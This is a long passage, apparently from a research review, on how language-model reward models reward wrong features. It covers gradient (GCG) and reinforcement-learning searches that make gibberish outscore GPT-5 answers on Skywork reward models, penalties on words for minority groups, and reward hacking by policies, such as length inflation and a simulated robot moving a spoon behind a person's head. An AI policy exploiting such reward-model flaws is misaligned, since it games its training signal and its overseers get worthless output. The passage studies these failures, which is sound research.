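To compare the scores with human opinion, the group used data from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two Wikipedia entries, with pictures, and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" The site converts their choices into ratings with the Elo system, which was designed for chess. The data covered 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 things by 12,515 users. For each reward model, the group scored the names of these things, which averaged about two words, as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

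The average tau between a reward model and the crowd was 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39. Between two reward models it was 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means that a reward model and the crowd put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models about 78%. Models that ranked higher on RewardBench didn't agree more with the crowd. The highest-ranked of the ten had the weakest correlation with the crowd, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ranked 19th, had the strongest.

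Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Another ranked "Sports bra" first, which the crowd ranked 2,167th, and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which the crowd ranked 3,997th. The crowd's favourite, the universe, came 320th on average. The crowd ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. Agreement was weak among the crowd's top hundred items, with a tau of 0.19, and weaker among its bottom hundred, with a tau of 0.08.

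The crowd's judgments are not a gold reward, because its members were volunteers rather than a representative sample, they saw pictures, and their question was vaguer than the one put to the models. The data also don't identify individual users, so we can't calculate how well two halves of the crowd would agree, and therefore how high a tau a perfect reward model could reach. The disagreement between reward models is stronger evidence, because all ten scored the same answers to the same question. Choosing a different reward model from the same leaderboard can change which answer scores highest.

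### Words for groups of people

Some of the lowest scores went to ordinary words for minority groups. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary, at −11.3. On the small Gemma model, a plural noun for Black people scored −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres" at −9.31. The two group terms each scored about 2.8 standard deviations below their model's average token. In the comparison with EloEverything, the crowd ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of 7,530, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The gap between the crowd and the models was similar for sexual terms.

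A low score may be reasonable here, because a group of people is an odd answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" and an offensive answer to the same question about the worst thing. The small Gemma model's lowest combined scores for "best" and "worst" included words for Jews, Africans, Asians and Arabs, but also for Germans and white people. Part of the effect may be a general penalty for naming any people as the best or worst thing. That would not explain why these words rank alongside words for killers, or why the models differ so much from the crowd.

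Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is the preference data. Labellers reject unsafe answers, which mention minority groups more often than ordinary answers do. A reward model could then learn to penalise the groups' names themselves, which would make the names a spurious feature. Hate speech detectors are known to make a similar mistake, flagging harmless sentences that contain words such as "Muslim" or "mosque". The explanation is plausible, but the group didn't check it against the training data, which developers document poorly. The experiment also can't show whether the penalty persists in full sentences, where the context makes clear whether a mention is hostile. If it persists, training against such a reward model would teach a policy to avoid mentioning these groups at all.

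### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

Longer answers need a method that tries only a tiny share of the possibilities, so the group used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Zou and colleagues introduced this algorithm in 2023 to find strings that make a chatbot comply with forbidden requests when added to the prompt.

A gradient shows how a network's output would respond to a slight change in its input, but tokens can't change slightly because there is nothing between one token and the next. GCG works around this at the first step of a language model, which looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called its embedding. *ADAPT* (2026), a method for finding text that activates a chosen feature inside a network, uses the same trick and explains that looking up a row of the table gives the same result as multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 in that token's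 place and 0 elsewhere, and that the multiplication has a gradient while the lookup doesn't.

Let row $i$ of a matrix $X$ be this vector for the token at position $i$, and let $L$ be the loss, the quantity that the search tries to reduce. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ at position $i$ changes $X_{ia}$ from 1 to 0 and $X_{ib}$ from 0 to 1. The estimated effect is

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial X_{ib}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial X_{ia}}$$

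A single backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every position and every token. For a 20-token answer and Gemma's vocabulary, that covers about 5 million possible swaps. The search then runs in a loop, which *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) summarises in much the same way:

1. Start from any string of the desired length, such as a row of x's.
2. Compute the gradient and list the most promising replacements for each token.
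3. Draw a batch of candidates from these lists, each of which differs from the current string by one token.
4. Run every candidate through the network to get its actual loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and go back to step 2.

The fourth step is necessary because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) states that the gradient "approximately ranks" the swaps. This ranking narrows millions of options to a batch small enough to score directly.

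Christian and colleagues changed the method to keep the prompt fixed and search for the answer. They replaced the original loss, which measured how far a chatbot's reply was from a target text, with a squared error on the reward, so that the search could push the score up or down. They also added modifications from a later version, Faster-GCG, because the original tends to return to strings it has already tried when the string has only two to five tokens. The number of tokens stays fixed during a search. The method needs the reward model's weights to compute gradients, whereas a search by reinforcement learning needs only the model's scores.

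### What the longer searches found

The group ran these searches on one reward model, the Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Some of the results were:

| Prompt | Starting string | Answer found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing, in one word | three dashes | `** LOVE **` | +9.05 |
| Greatest thing, in one word | three x's | code fragments | −12.59 |
| Best thing | row of x's | `Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend !` | +9.68 |
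| Best thing | row of x's | code fragments | −16.97 |
| Worst thing | row of x's | `PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. ** This famous response WINS !` | +7.52 |

The negative scores come from searches for the lowest-scoring answer.

Chatbot answers usually mark bold type with pairs of asterisks. Without them, "LOVE" scored 4.59 for the same prompt and model, so the asterisks added about 4.5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a prediction that people would choose the version with asterisks about 99% of the time.

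The highest-scoring answer about the best thing ever is ungrammatical, but it is on topic and warm in tone, has a phrase in bold, and ends with a friendly farewell. The highest-scoring answer about the worst thing ever avoids the question, as the high-scoring single tokens did. It also includes a claim to a doctorate and an announcement that the response wins, neither of which is relevant to the question.

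Code fragments scored very low for both questions, so this reward model doesn't reward text simply for being meaningless. This is weak evidence about other kinds of nonsense, because the code turned up in a search for low scores. The result also doesn't hold for every model, since code fragments appear near the top of the larger Llama model's list. Zhang and colleagues have since used reinforcement learning to find gibberish that other reward models score highly.

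GCG can miss the highest-scoring answer. In a search for a three-token answer about the greatest thing, it reached only 9.05 when it started from dashes, but 9.45 when it started from x's, with an answer built around "LIFE". The scores in the table are therefore lower bounds on the highest score possible at each length. The group also reports no score for a well-written reference answer to the same prompts, so although the ungrammatical string that got +9.68 scored far above a single good word, we don't know whether it would beat a good sentence.

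### Short answers and few models

The exhaustive search used three similar prompts, all asking for an extreme in one word. In their follow-up, Christian and colleagues extended it to 54 prompts, half positive and half negative, and again found consistent differences between Gemma and Llama reward models, but they didn't repeat every other test on the larger set. The new prompts also call for very short answers, while a reward model in ordinary training mostly scores whole paragraphs. The group describes the GCG results as preliminary evidence that the one-token findings carry over to longer text. That seems right, since the results come from a handful of searches on one small model.

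*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tried a related search on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. At each position, the search keeps a mixture of possible tokens and gradually forces it towards a single one. On competition mathematics problems, adding 100 optimised tokens raised the reward given by a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.237 to 0.954. The tokens worked almost as well on the following year's competition, raising the reward from 0.305 to 0.924. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward rose only from 0.287 to 0.352. The paper attributes some of this resistance to the larger model's size, but two models are weak evidence for that, and a failed search doesn't show that no high-scoring strings exist.

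## Can gibberish outscore a good answer, and what do random tokens show?

Gibberish can score far higher than a good answer, at least on the two reward models that Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (earlier titled *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*). They trained language models to produce strings of nonsense, and more than nine in ten of these strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Unlike the gradient searches that Christian and colleagues ran, this attack needs only the reward model's scores, and its strings run to 2,048 tokens.

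The group also scored random tokens, which almost never beat GPT-5. So the reward models don't simply give high scores to anything strange, but this comparison doesn't show what they do reward.

### Writing in another model's tokens

In ordinary training, software turns the policy's tokens into text and then splits the text into the reward model's own tokens, because the two models may number their vocabularies differently.

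Zhang and colleagues removed the detour. They used a fixed mapping $\Phi$ that replaces each of the policy's tokens with a token from the reward model's vocabulary, and scored the result:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r\big(x,\; \Phi(y_1), \Phi(y_2), \dots, \Phi(y_T)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the policy's answer. The prompt $x$ stays readable.

They tried two mappings. The first, the identity mapping, keeps each token's number. If the policy writes token 5,000, the reward model receives token 5,000 of its own vocabulary, which is usually unrelated text. This produces nonsense only when the vocabularies differ, so the group paired a Qwen policy with a Llama reward model and a Llama policy with a Qwen reward model. The second, a random permutation, shuffles the vocabulary once but leaves special tokens, such as end-of-turn markers, unchanged. It resembles a substitution cipher applied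 to tokens instead of letters, and it produces nonsense even when the two models share a vocabulary.

The mapping probably makes gibberish easier to find. A normal policy starts with readable answers that already score fairly well, and small steps towards nonsense are likely to lower the score, so training is unlikely to push it that way. With the mapping, everything the policy writes is turned into gibberish, so the search starts there.

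The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning. The group used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers, and each answer gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the scores of the other seven. If seven answers score −18 and one scores −10, the last one gets an advantage of about 2.5, even though −10 is a terrible score. The policy can therefore raise its score from a very low starting point as long as its answers score differently.

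The training prompts were 10,000 real user messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Training went through the prompts ten times, with eight answers to each prompt per pass, for a total of about 800,000 scored answers. The learning rate was standard, so the attack didn't depend on unusually aggressive training.

Both reward models have 8 billion parameters and belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The Llama model ranked first and the Qwen model sixth on RewardBench 2, the successor to the leaderboard that Christian and colleagues used. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the series was trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, about 400 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020. Both models still scored some inputs too highly, despite their high ranks and very large training dataset.

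### Scores after training

The group tested the policies on 100 other prompts, with eight answers to each. The attack success rate is the share of those 800 answers that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Answers | Llama reward model, mean score | Success rate | Qwen reward model, mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
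| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Mapped answers before training | −18.15 | 1.1% | – | – |
| Identity mapping after training | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation after training | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The identity mapping outscores GPT-5 by 16 points on the Llama reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is equivalent to predicting that people would prefer the gibberish with odds of about ten million to one. Its lead of nearly 9 points on the Qwen reward model corresponds to odds of about 6,000 to one.

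The permutation did better than the identity mapping on the Llama reward model and worse on the Qwen one. The Qwen results don't isolate the effect of the mapping, because the group used a Llama policy with the identity mapping and a Qwen policy with the permutation.

With the permutation, 57 of the 800 answers failed to beat GPT-5 on the Qwen reward model. Of these, 48 came from six prompts on which all eight answers failed. So whether an answer beat GPT-5 depended much more on the prompt than on which of its eight answers was used. On average, the best of a prompt's eight answers scored only about 1.5 points above the worst.

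A reader can see that these answers are worthless without a gold model or a panel of labellers. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. One answer mixes Turkish, Russian and Hebrew fragments with code such as `LoginPage`, and repeats the German word for "now", the name of the Chinese city Nantong and a Chinese word for "tasty". The Qwen reward model gave it +15.56 and GPT-5's story +14.38. Another string that outscored GPT-5 on the same reward model contains `assertNotNull`. In the one-token search by Christian and colleagues, the similar token `.assertFalse` got the lowest score in a small Llama model's vocabulary.

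With the identity mapping, the strings for the Llama reward model are mostly reserved tokens (spare vocabulary entries that stand for no text), along with short broken fragments. One of these strings scored +36.75 on a prompt where GPT-5's answer scored +15.06.

The policies took many training steps to find such strings. On the Llama reward model, the average score started at about −17 and rose slowly over the first 500 steps, which used about 256,000 scored answers. It then climbed steeply and passed the GPT-5 average before step 1,500.

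### GPT-5's answers as the bar

The success rates depend on how high GPT-5's answers score, and a single GPT-5 answer, though good, may not be the highest-scoring readable answer. Drawing many GPT-5 answers to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one would raise the score that gibberish has to beat, and a policy trained on the same reward model through the normal text interface might raise it further. The 16-point gap compares an optimised string with an answer that nobody had optimised for this reward model, so it shows that gibberish can outscore a good answer, but not that it outscores every readable one.

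Human answers would be another useful reference, and they already exist for these prompts. The 100 test prompts come from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how varied a language model's answers are. Eight of its authors answered every prompt, often in a word or two. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly, they suggested "Jumpy", "Winter" and "Greg", and for the best car to get in 2023 one of them wrote "Honda Civic". The attack paper reports no scores for these answers. *NoveltyBench* scored them with an older Skywork reward model, but only as part of a measure that also rewards variety, so the result doesn't show how a typical human answer compares with a typical model answer.

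Human answers would probably be easier to outscore than GPT-5's. In *HREF* (2024), several judge models, which are language models prompted to compare answers, all strongly preferred model-written answers to human-written ones. This is only indirect evidence, because a judge model works differently from a reward model that outputs a single number. But if the Skywork models have the same tendency, the gibberish would beat human answers by even more than it beats GPT-5's.

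A better test would use answers that people preferred. Preference datasets contain millions of prompts with a chosen answer, and one could train the same attack on some of these prompts and test it on the rest. This would compare the attack with the kind of answer the reward model was trained to score highly, and the result wouldn't depend on how highly a reward model scores GPT-5's style.

### What random tokens rule out

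One objection to the experiment is that any sufficiently strange input might get an extreme score, so the policies may have learned only to produce strange text. A reward model learns from pairs of ordinary answers, and nothing in its training determines how it scores nonsense.

The random-token baseline tests whether strangeness alone earns a high score. For each prompt, the group drew eight sequences of 2,048 token numbers, each chosen uniformly at random from the policy's vocabulary, and fed them directly to the reward model. None of the 800 sequences beat GPT-5 on the Llama reward model, and 1% did on the Qwen reward model. If strangeness were enough, these sequences should have scored at least as well as the trained policies' output, which has some regularity, but they scored more than 20 points lower. Length alone isn't enough either, since the random sequences are as long as the longest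 answers the policies could write.

The mapping doesn't produce the high scores on its own. In case the reward model overrates the structure of mapped language, the group scored mapped answers from the policy before any training. These answers averaged −18.15 on the Llama reward model, so the later rise must come from the training.

That figure is also almost 15 points lower than the average for random tokens, even though both kinds of input are gibberish. One likely reason is that mapped language repeats tokens as ordinary language does. Whatever token replaces "the" recurs every few words, whereas uniformly random tokens rarely repeat. The two sets may also differ in length, because an untrained policy often stops well before 2,048 tokens. Whatever the reason, the scores of random tokens are a poor guide to the scores of other kinds of gibberish.

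The untrained policy's 1.1% success rate is also odd, because it means that nine mapped answers beat GPT-5 even though mapped answers scored much lower on average than random tokens. A few weak GPT-5 answers can't fully explain this, since random tokens never beat GPT-5 on any prompt. Each of the nine must have scored higher than all eight random sequences for its prompt. Mapped answers' scores therefore vary far more than those of random tokens. This may be part of why the attack works, since GRPO learns from differences among the eight answers to a prompt and learns little when they are all equally bad.

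### How far random tokens are from the reference

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how unlikely it is that a random sequence would beat GPT-5. On the Llama reward model, the lowest of the eight random scores for a prompt averaged −4.16 and the highest averaged −2.33, a range of 1.83 points. Eight draws from a normal distribution have an average range of 2.847 standard deviations, so

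$$\sigma \approx \frac{1.83}{2.847} \approx 0.643, \qquad \frac{17.48 - (-3.42)}{0.643} \approx 32.5$$

The average GPT-5 score is therefore about 32 standard deviations above the average random score. For the Qwen reward model, the standard deviation is 0.77 and the gap is 21 standard deviations.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, the chance that a random sequence would reach GPT-5's average on the Llama reward model would be about $10^{-231}$. Even the best of 800,000 random sequences, as many as the policy tried during training, would score only about 3 points above the random average, still slightly below zero.

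The figure of $10^{-231}$ shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on the shape of the distribution very far from any data. There are signs that the shape isn't quite normal. Of eight random scores on the Llama reward model, the highest was 1.09 points above the mean and the lowest was 0.74 below it, so the scores seem to extend further above the mean than below it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a slight skew in the same direction, and heavier tails than a normal distribution, for 30,000 random sequences scored with a different reward model.

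Without the assumption of normality, the data support a much weaker conclusion. Zero successes in 800 draws are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Knowing the standard deviation lowers that limit to about 0.1%, because in any distribution at most about one draw in a thousand can be 32.5 standard deviations or more above the mean. But that rate would still produce about 800 successes in 800,000 draws. So the baseline doesn't strictly rule out that random sampling with the same budget would have found a winning string, though the distribution would have to be very odd. Scoring 800,000 random sequences would test this, and would need about as many calls to the reward model as one training run.

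The estimate also uses averages over prompts, and individual prompts can be very different. A distance of 21 standard deviations should make success practically impossible on the Qwen reward model, yet 1% of the 800 random sequences succeeded. That is eight sequences, the number used for each prompt, so the most likely explanation is a single prompt on which GPT-5's answer scored lower than random tokens. Several of the test prompts ask for something like the roll of an imaginary die, which gives a reward model little to judge.

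A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{10{,}460}$ sequences of 2,048 tokens. Even if the normal distribution held that far into the tail, and a random sequence had only a $10^{-231}$ probability of beating GPT-5's average, more than $10^{10{,}000}$ sequences would beat it. Random sampling measures how common such sequences are, but a search needs to find only one, so a reward model can give low scores to every random sequence anyone draws and still fail under search.

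### The last 256 tokens

The successful strings score well only when they are nearly complete. Zhang and colleagues truncated them at 256-token intervals and scored each version. Below 1,024 tokens, both reward models gave low or negative scores. On the Llama reward model, the score was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's average, but more than +30 at the full 2,048.

The group concludes that the reward models have a weakness in which certain patterns trigger extreme scores only in long answers. The strings are within the length allowed in the reward models' training, which was up to 16,000 tokens. Random sequences of 2,048 tokens score badly, so any effect of length must depend on what the tokens are.

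The test can't exclude another explanation. Training also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so if the policy usually wrote up to the limit, training rewarded only the complete string. A reward model of this type also computes its score from the network's state at the end of the text, which may give the closing tokens a special role. Cutting a string short both reduces its length and removes its ending, so either change could lower the score.

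Two experiments could separate these effects. One is to remove tokens from the middle of the string and keep the last 256. If the score stays high, the ending matters more than the length. The other is to train a new policy with a limit of 1,024 tokens. If its strings score just as well, with a similar jump shortly before 1,024, the jump reflects the length limit used in training.

### Controls that would say more

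Uniformly random tokens differ from the successful strings in several ways besides the score, most visibly in repetition. A random sequence of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has only about 16 pairs of identical tokens, while the successful strings repeat the same few fragments many times. The random baseline therefore doesn't show whether heavy repetition alone could earn a high score. The mapped answers from the untrained policy repeat tokens as much as ordinary language does, and they scored worse than random tokens, but they are still much less repetitive than the strings the search found.

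Reserved tokens are another difference, and on the Llama reward model they may come partly from how Qwen tokens were mapped to Llama tokens. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 entries and Llama 3's has about 128,000, so under the identity mapping some 24,000 Qwen tokens have no counterpart. The group replaced all of them with the last entry in Llama's vocabulary, a reserved token, which gave the policy thousands of ways to produce it. If the random baseline followed the same rule, that token made up roughly 15% of the random sequences. In that case, scattered copies of the token aren't enough for a high score. An unbroken run might be, but no baseline consisted only of reserved tokens.

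The permutation result limits how much this detail can explain. The permutation leaves special tokens in place, so it can't turn ordinary tokens into reserved ones, yet it still reached the highest score on the Llama reward model. The policy could still write reserved tokens directly, but the attack works without the replacement rule.

Shuffling the tokens in a successful string would be an informative control that takes little compute. It changes only the order, so the length, the amount of repetition and the share of reserved tokens stay the same. If the shuffled strings still scored above +30, the search would have found a set of tokens that the reward model overrates in almost any order. If they fell to around −3, the order would be essential, and the weakness would be much more specific. Shuffling whole blocks of 256 tokens would also show whether the ending has a special effect on the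 score.

The opposite control keeps the pattern of repetition and changes the tokens. One would apply a new random permutation to a successful string, replacing each distinct token with a different one wherever it occurs. If the new string still scored high, that would suggest that repetition itself raises the score. A low score would suggest that the particular tokens matter.

It would also help to test a string found for one prompt on the other 99. The attack worked on prompts that the policy had not seen in training, which suggests that the strings depend little on the question. But the policy still receives each prompt as input and may adapt its answer. If one fixed string outscored GPT-5's answer on every prompt, the reward model would be ignoring the question when it scored that string.

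The attack gives tokens directly to the reward model, without converting them to text and tokenizing that text again. A further check is to add this conversion and see whether the high score survives. The conversion doesn't always return the same tokens, because text built from unusual pieces may be split into standard ones. If a string loses its high score, it still reveals a flaw in the reward model, but a policy in ordinary training couldn't use that string to exploit it. A string that keeps its score is a practical danger, because any policy that happened to write the text would earn the reward. The scores in the table were measured without the conversion, so they describe the reward model on its own.

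### Two reward models from one developer

The two reward models have different base language models and vocabularies, so the weakness isn't specific to Llama or to Qwen. But they come from the same developer and share their preference data and training method. Any of these might cause the weakness, and the experiment includes no reward model from another source for comparison.

Results from other kinds of search suggest that reward models differ a good deal. Besides the two Skywork process reward models described earlier, *Reward Under Attack* tested one from Qwen. Searching for 100 tokens to insert before flawed solutions failed to raise its reward, which fell from 0.658 to 0.437. The paper's explanation is that this model's reward for a solution is the lowest score of any step, so a gain on one step doesn't help if another step gets worse. This doesn't make the model safe, since the same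 paper's reinforcement learning runs reached the maximum reward on it.

The paper also compares optimised tokens with random ones, by altering strings slightly and measuring the size of the high-reward region around them. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process model, this region was 2.2 times as large around 100 optimised tokens as around 100 random ones. Here too, high scores depended on the search and not on how strange the tokens were. But the optimised tokens were typically connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", whereas the Skywork answer-level models reward multilingual fragments. The tokens a search finds evidently depend on the reward model and perhaps also on the search method.

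Other evidence that gibberish can score well is more limited. *Writing-Zero* (2025) mentions a policy that drifted into unreadable text while training against a different reward model, without token mapping. Bukharin and colleagues attacked several reward models with reinforcement learning, but limited their search to readable text. Running the token-mapping attack on a dozen reward models from different developers would show whether Skywork's are typical. The attack only requires sending the models token sequences and getting scores back, so it doesn't need access to their weights.

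## How does a reward model come to reward topic, length and other wrong features?

A reward model learns which properties of an answer correlate with people's choices, whether or not people chose the answer for those properties. This explains many of the flaws that appear with readable text, such as high scores for long answers and low scores for web links. It explains high scores for gibberish less directly, because preference pairs rarely contain similar text.

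### A worked example

Suppose labellers compare 100 pairs of answers and try to pick the more accurate one. In every pair, exactly one answer mentions a subject T, and labellers prefer that answer in 80 pairs. Now take a reward model that can detect only whether an answer mentions T. It gives a score of $w$ to an answer that does and 0 to an answer that doesn't, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the answer with T wins with probability $\sigma(w)$. The total loss is

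$$L(w) = -80 \log \sigma(w) - 20 \log \sigma(-w)$$

Its slope is $100\,\sigma(w) - 80$, which is zero when $\sigma(w) = 0.8$. The best weight is therefore

$$w = \ln\frac{80}{20} \approx 1.39$$

This reward model has no information about accuracy, yet it matches the labellers' choices on 80% of pairs. It would do about as well on held-out pairs from the same source, so its agreement rate would not reveal the problem.

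A search exposes the problem because any answer that mentions T gets the highest possible score. If 5% of the base policy's answers mention T, best-of-16 sampling has a 56% chance of returning one of them. Reinforcement learning favors T much more strongly. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of mentioning T by $e^{1.39/0.1}$, or about a million. A policy that mentioned T in one answer out of a thousand would then omit it from only about one in a thousand, without becoming more accurate.

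### What data would separate the two causes

Real reward models can detect many properties, perhaps including accuracy, but a model that can detect accuracy may still reward T. Suppose the answer with T is the more accurate one in all 100 pairs, and labellers recognise this and prefer it in 80 of them. If $w_T$ and $w_A$ are the weights on T and on accuracy, every pair has the same score difference, $w_T + w_A$. Training sets this sum to 1.39 but doesn't determine how it is split between the two weights, and even a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't determine it.

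The split then depends on how strongly the network's internal state represents each property. For a linear score trained by gradient descent from zero weights, each property's contribution is proportional to the square of its signal strength. If the signal for T is three times as strong as the signal for accuracy, T contributes 1.25 points and accuracy 0.14. T will probably get the larger share, because a subject is easy to recognise from a few words, while accuracy often depends on facts outside the text.

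*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) creates such a confound on purpose. It filters a set of restaurant reviews down to 4,038, keeping only positive reviews that mention ambience and negative ones that don't. A model trained on them learns to predict positive sentiment whenever a review mentions ambience. This model isn't a reward model, but it learns the same kind of shortcut.

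To separate the causes, developers need pairs in which T and accuracy don't go together. If labellers follow their real criterion 80% of the time, 100 new pairs would come out like this:

| New pairs | If accuracy is the reason | If T is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The answer with T is less accurate | T wins 20 | T wins 80 |
| Only one answer mentions T, both equally accurate | T wins 50 | T wins 80 |
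| Both mention T, one more accurate | The accurate answer wins 80 | The accurate answer wins 50 |

Adding pairs in which the answer with T is less accurate helps even a reward model that can't detect accuracy. If labellers are judging accuracy, adding 100 such pairs to the original data leaves T winning 100 pairs out of 200, so its weight falls to $\ln(100/100) = 0$. Pairs of equally good answers (ties) measure the effect of T directly, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose which ties to train on.

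All of this requires someone to suspect T first. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that disagreement among labellers can sometimes make this unnecessary. If T sways one labeller and politeness sways another, but both labellers care about accuracy, then accuracy is the only influence they share, and an algorithm can in principle isolate it. The proof assumes that every labeller responds to all the real reasons and that no spurious feature influences everyone. If all labellers share a bias, an algorithm can't use their choices to distinguish it from a real reason.

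### How a topic gets into the score

Topic needs more care than the example suggests, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if the prompt is about T and 0 otherwise, let $t(y)$ be 1 if the answer discusses T, and let $s(y)$ measure some other property of the answer, such as whether it refuses the request. A simple reward model might compute

$$r(x,y) = a\,t(x) + b\,t(y) + \big[c + d\,t(x)\big]\,s(y)$$

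The difference between the scores of answers A and B is then

$$b\,\big[t(A) - t(B)\big] + \big[c + d\,t(x)\big]\,\big[s(A) - s(B)\big]$$

The term $a\,t(x)$ cancels because it depends only on the prompt. If both answers discuss T, the term with $b$ cancels too. A dataset containing only cooking questions and answers about cooking would therefore teach the reward model nothing about whether cooking deserves a high score.

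The weight $b$ comes only from pairs in which the answers differ in subject. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied seven preference datasets with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a representation into a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers applied them to the difference between the two answers' text embeddings, had a language model describe each feature, and estimated how each one affected the chance of winning while controlling for length. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points. If the effect is symmetric, the answer that emphasised it won about 33% of the time, which would give T a weight of about −0.7.

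The labellers probably had nothing against sustainability, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When the group read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts and that labellers had rejected answers for going off topic. A reward model trained on these data could correctly learn to penalise irrelevance, or it could wrongly learn to penalise sustainability even when the prompt asks about it. The group warned of the second outcome but didn't test whether it happens.

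The way developers generate answers affects how often the answers differ in subject. For Community Alignment, one language model wrote four answers to each prompt under instructions to express diverse values, and the answers differed mainly in content. PRISM, another of the seven datasets, sampled answers from 21 language models, and these differed more in style, tone and willingness to engage. More diverse answers let developers measure more preferences, but they also make a topic confound more likely.

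The weight $d$ lets the prompt's subject change how much another property counts. This is often right, since a refusal suits only some requests. It becomes a problem when the subject merely indicates who labelled the data. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two could reduce its loss by rewarding jokes in answers about subjects that Reddit users tend to discuss, whether or not the person asking wants them.

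The weight $a$ matters only when developers compare scores across prompts, for example by keeping every training example that scores above 5. Such a filter could discard good answers on one subject and keep bad answers on another. GRPO does not have this problem because it subtracts each prompt's average score.

### Accurate reward models that reward the wrong thing

Researchers call this kind of mistake causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in simulated robots, where a known formula supplies the gold reward. In three separate tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch. For each task, the team used the formula to label 52,326 pairs of recorded attempts, trained a small reward network on the labels, and trained a policy on that network's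 reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain these failures, because the learned rewards were higher for the failing policies than for the successful ones. In the feeding task, the learned reward averaged 277 for the failing policies and 124 for the successful ones.

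In most of the feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward network learned to give more reward for a lower signed distance between the spoon and the mouth. This distance shrinks as the spoon approaches, reaches zero at the mouth and turns negative behind it, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored better than feeding the person. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with success in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The policy folded the arm and spun it at speeds far outside the data, where even a small weight added a lot of reward.

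Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed helped greatly with reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input. Hiding the food, a relevant input, from the reward network cut success at feeding from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A reward model for text may have a similar problem if labellers look up facts it can't access.

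Noisy labels also made the policies much worse while accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Some reward networks with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. In the scratching task, more data and larger networks didn't solve the problem, but adding an input that directly indicated a successful scratch improved performance sharply. This fits the worked example, where training favours whatever the network can detect easily.

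These networks had only two hidden layers and received a short list of measurements, whereas a language model starts with a rich representation of text, so the failure rates in the table may not carry over to language models. The reasoning still does. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies it to language, arguing that limited preference data can't distinguish the true reward from wrong alternatives.

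### Length in early reward models

Length is the best-documented wrong feature in language reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT uses human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD uses automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies.

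| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

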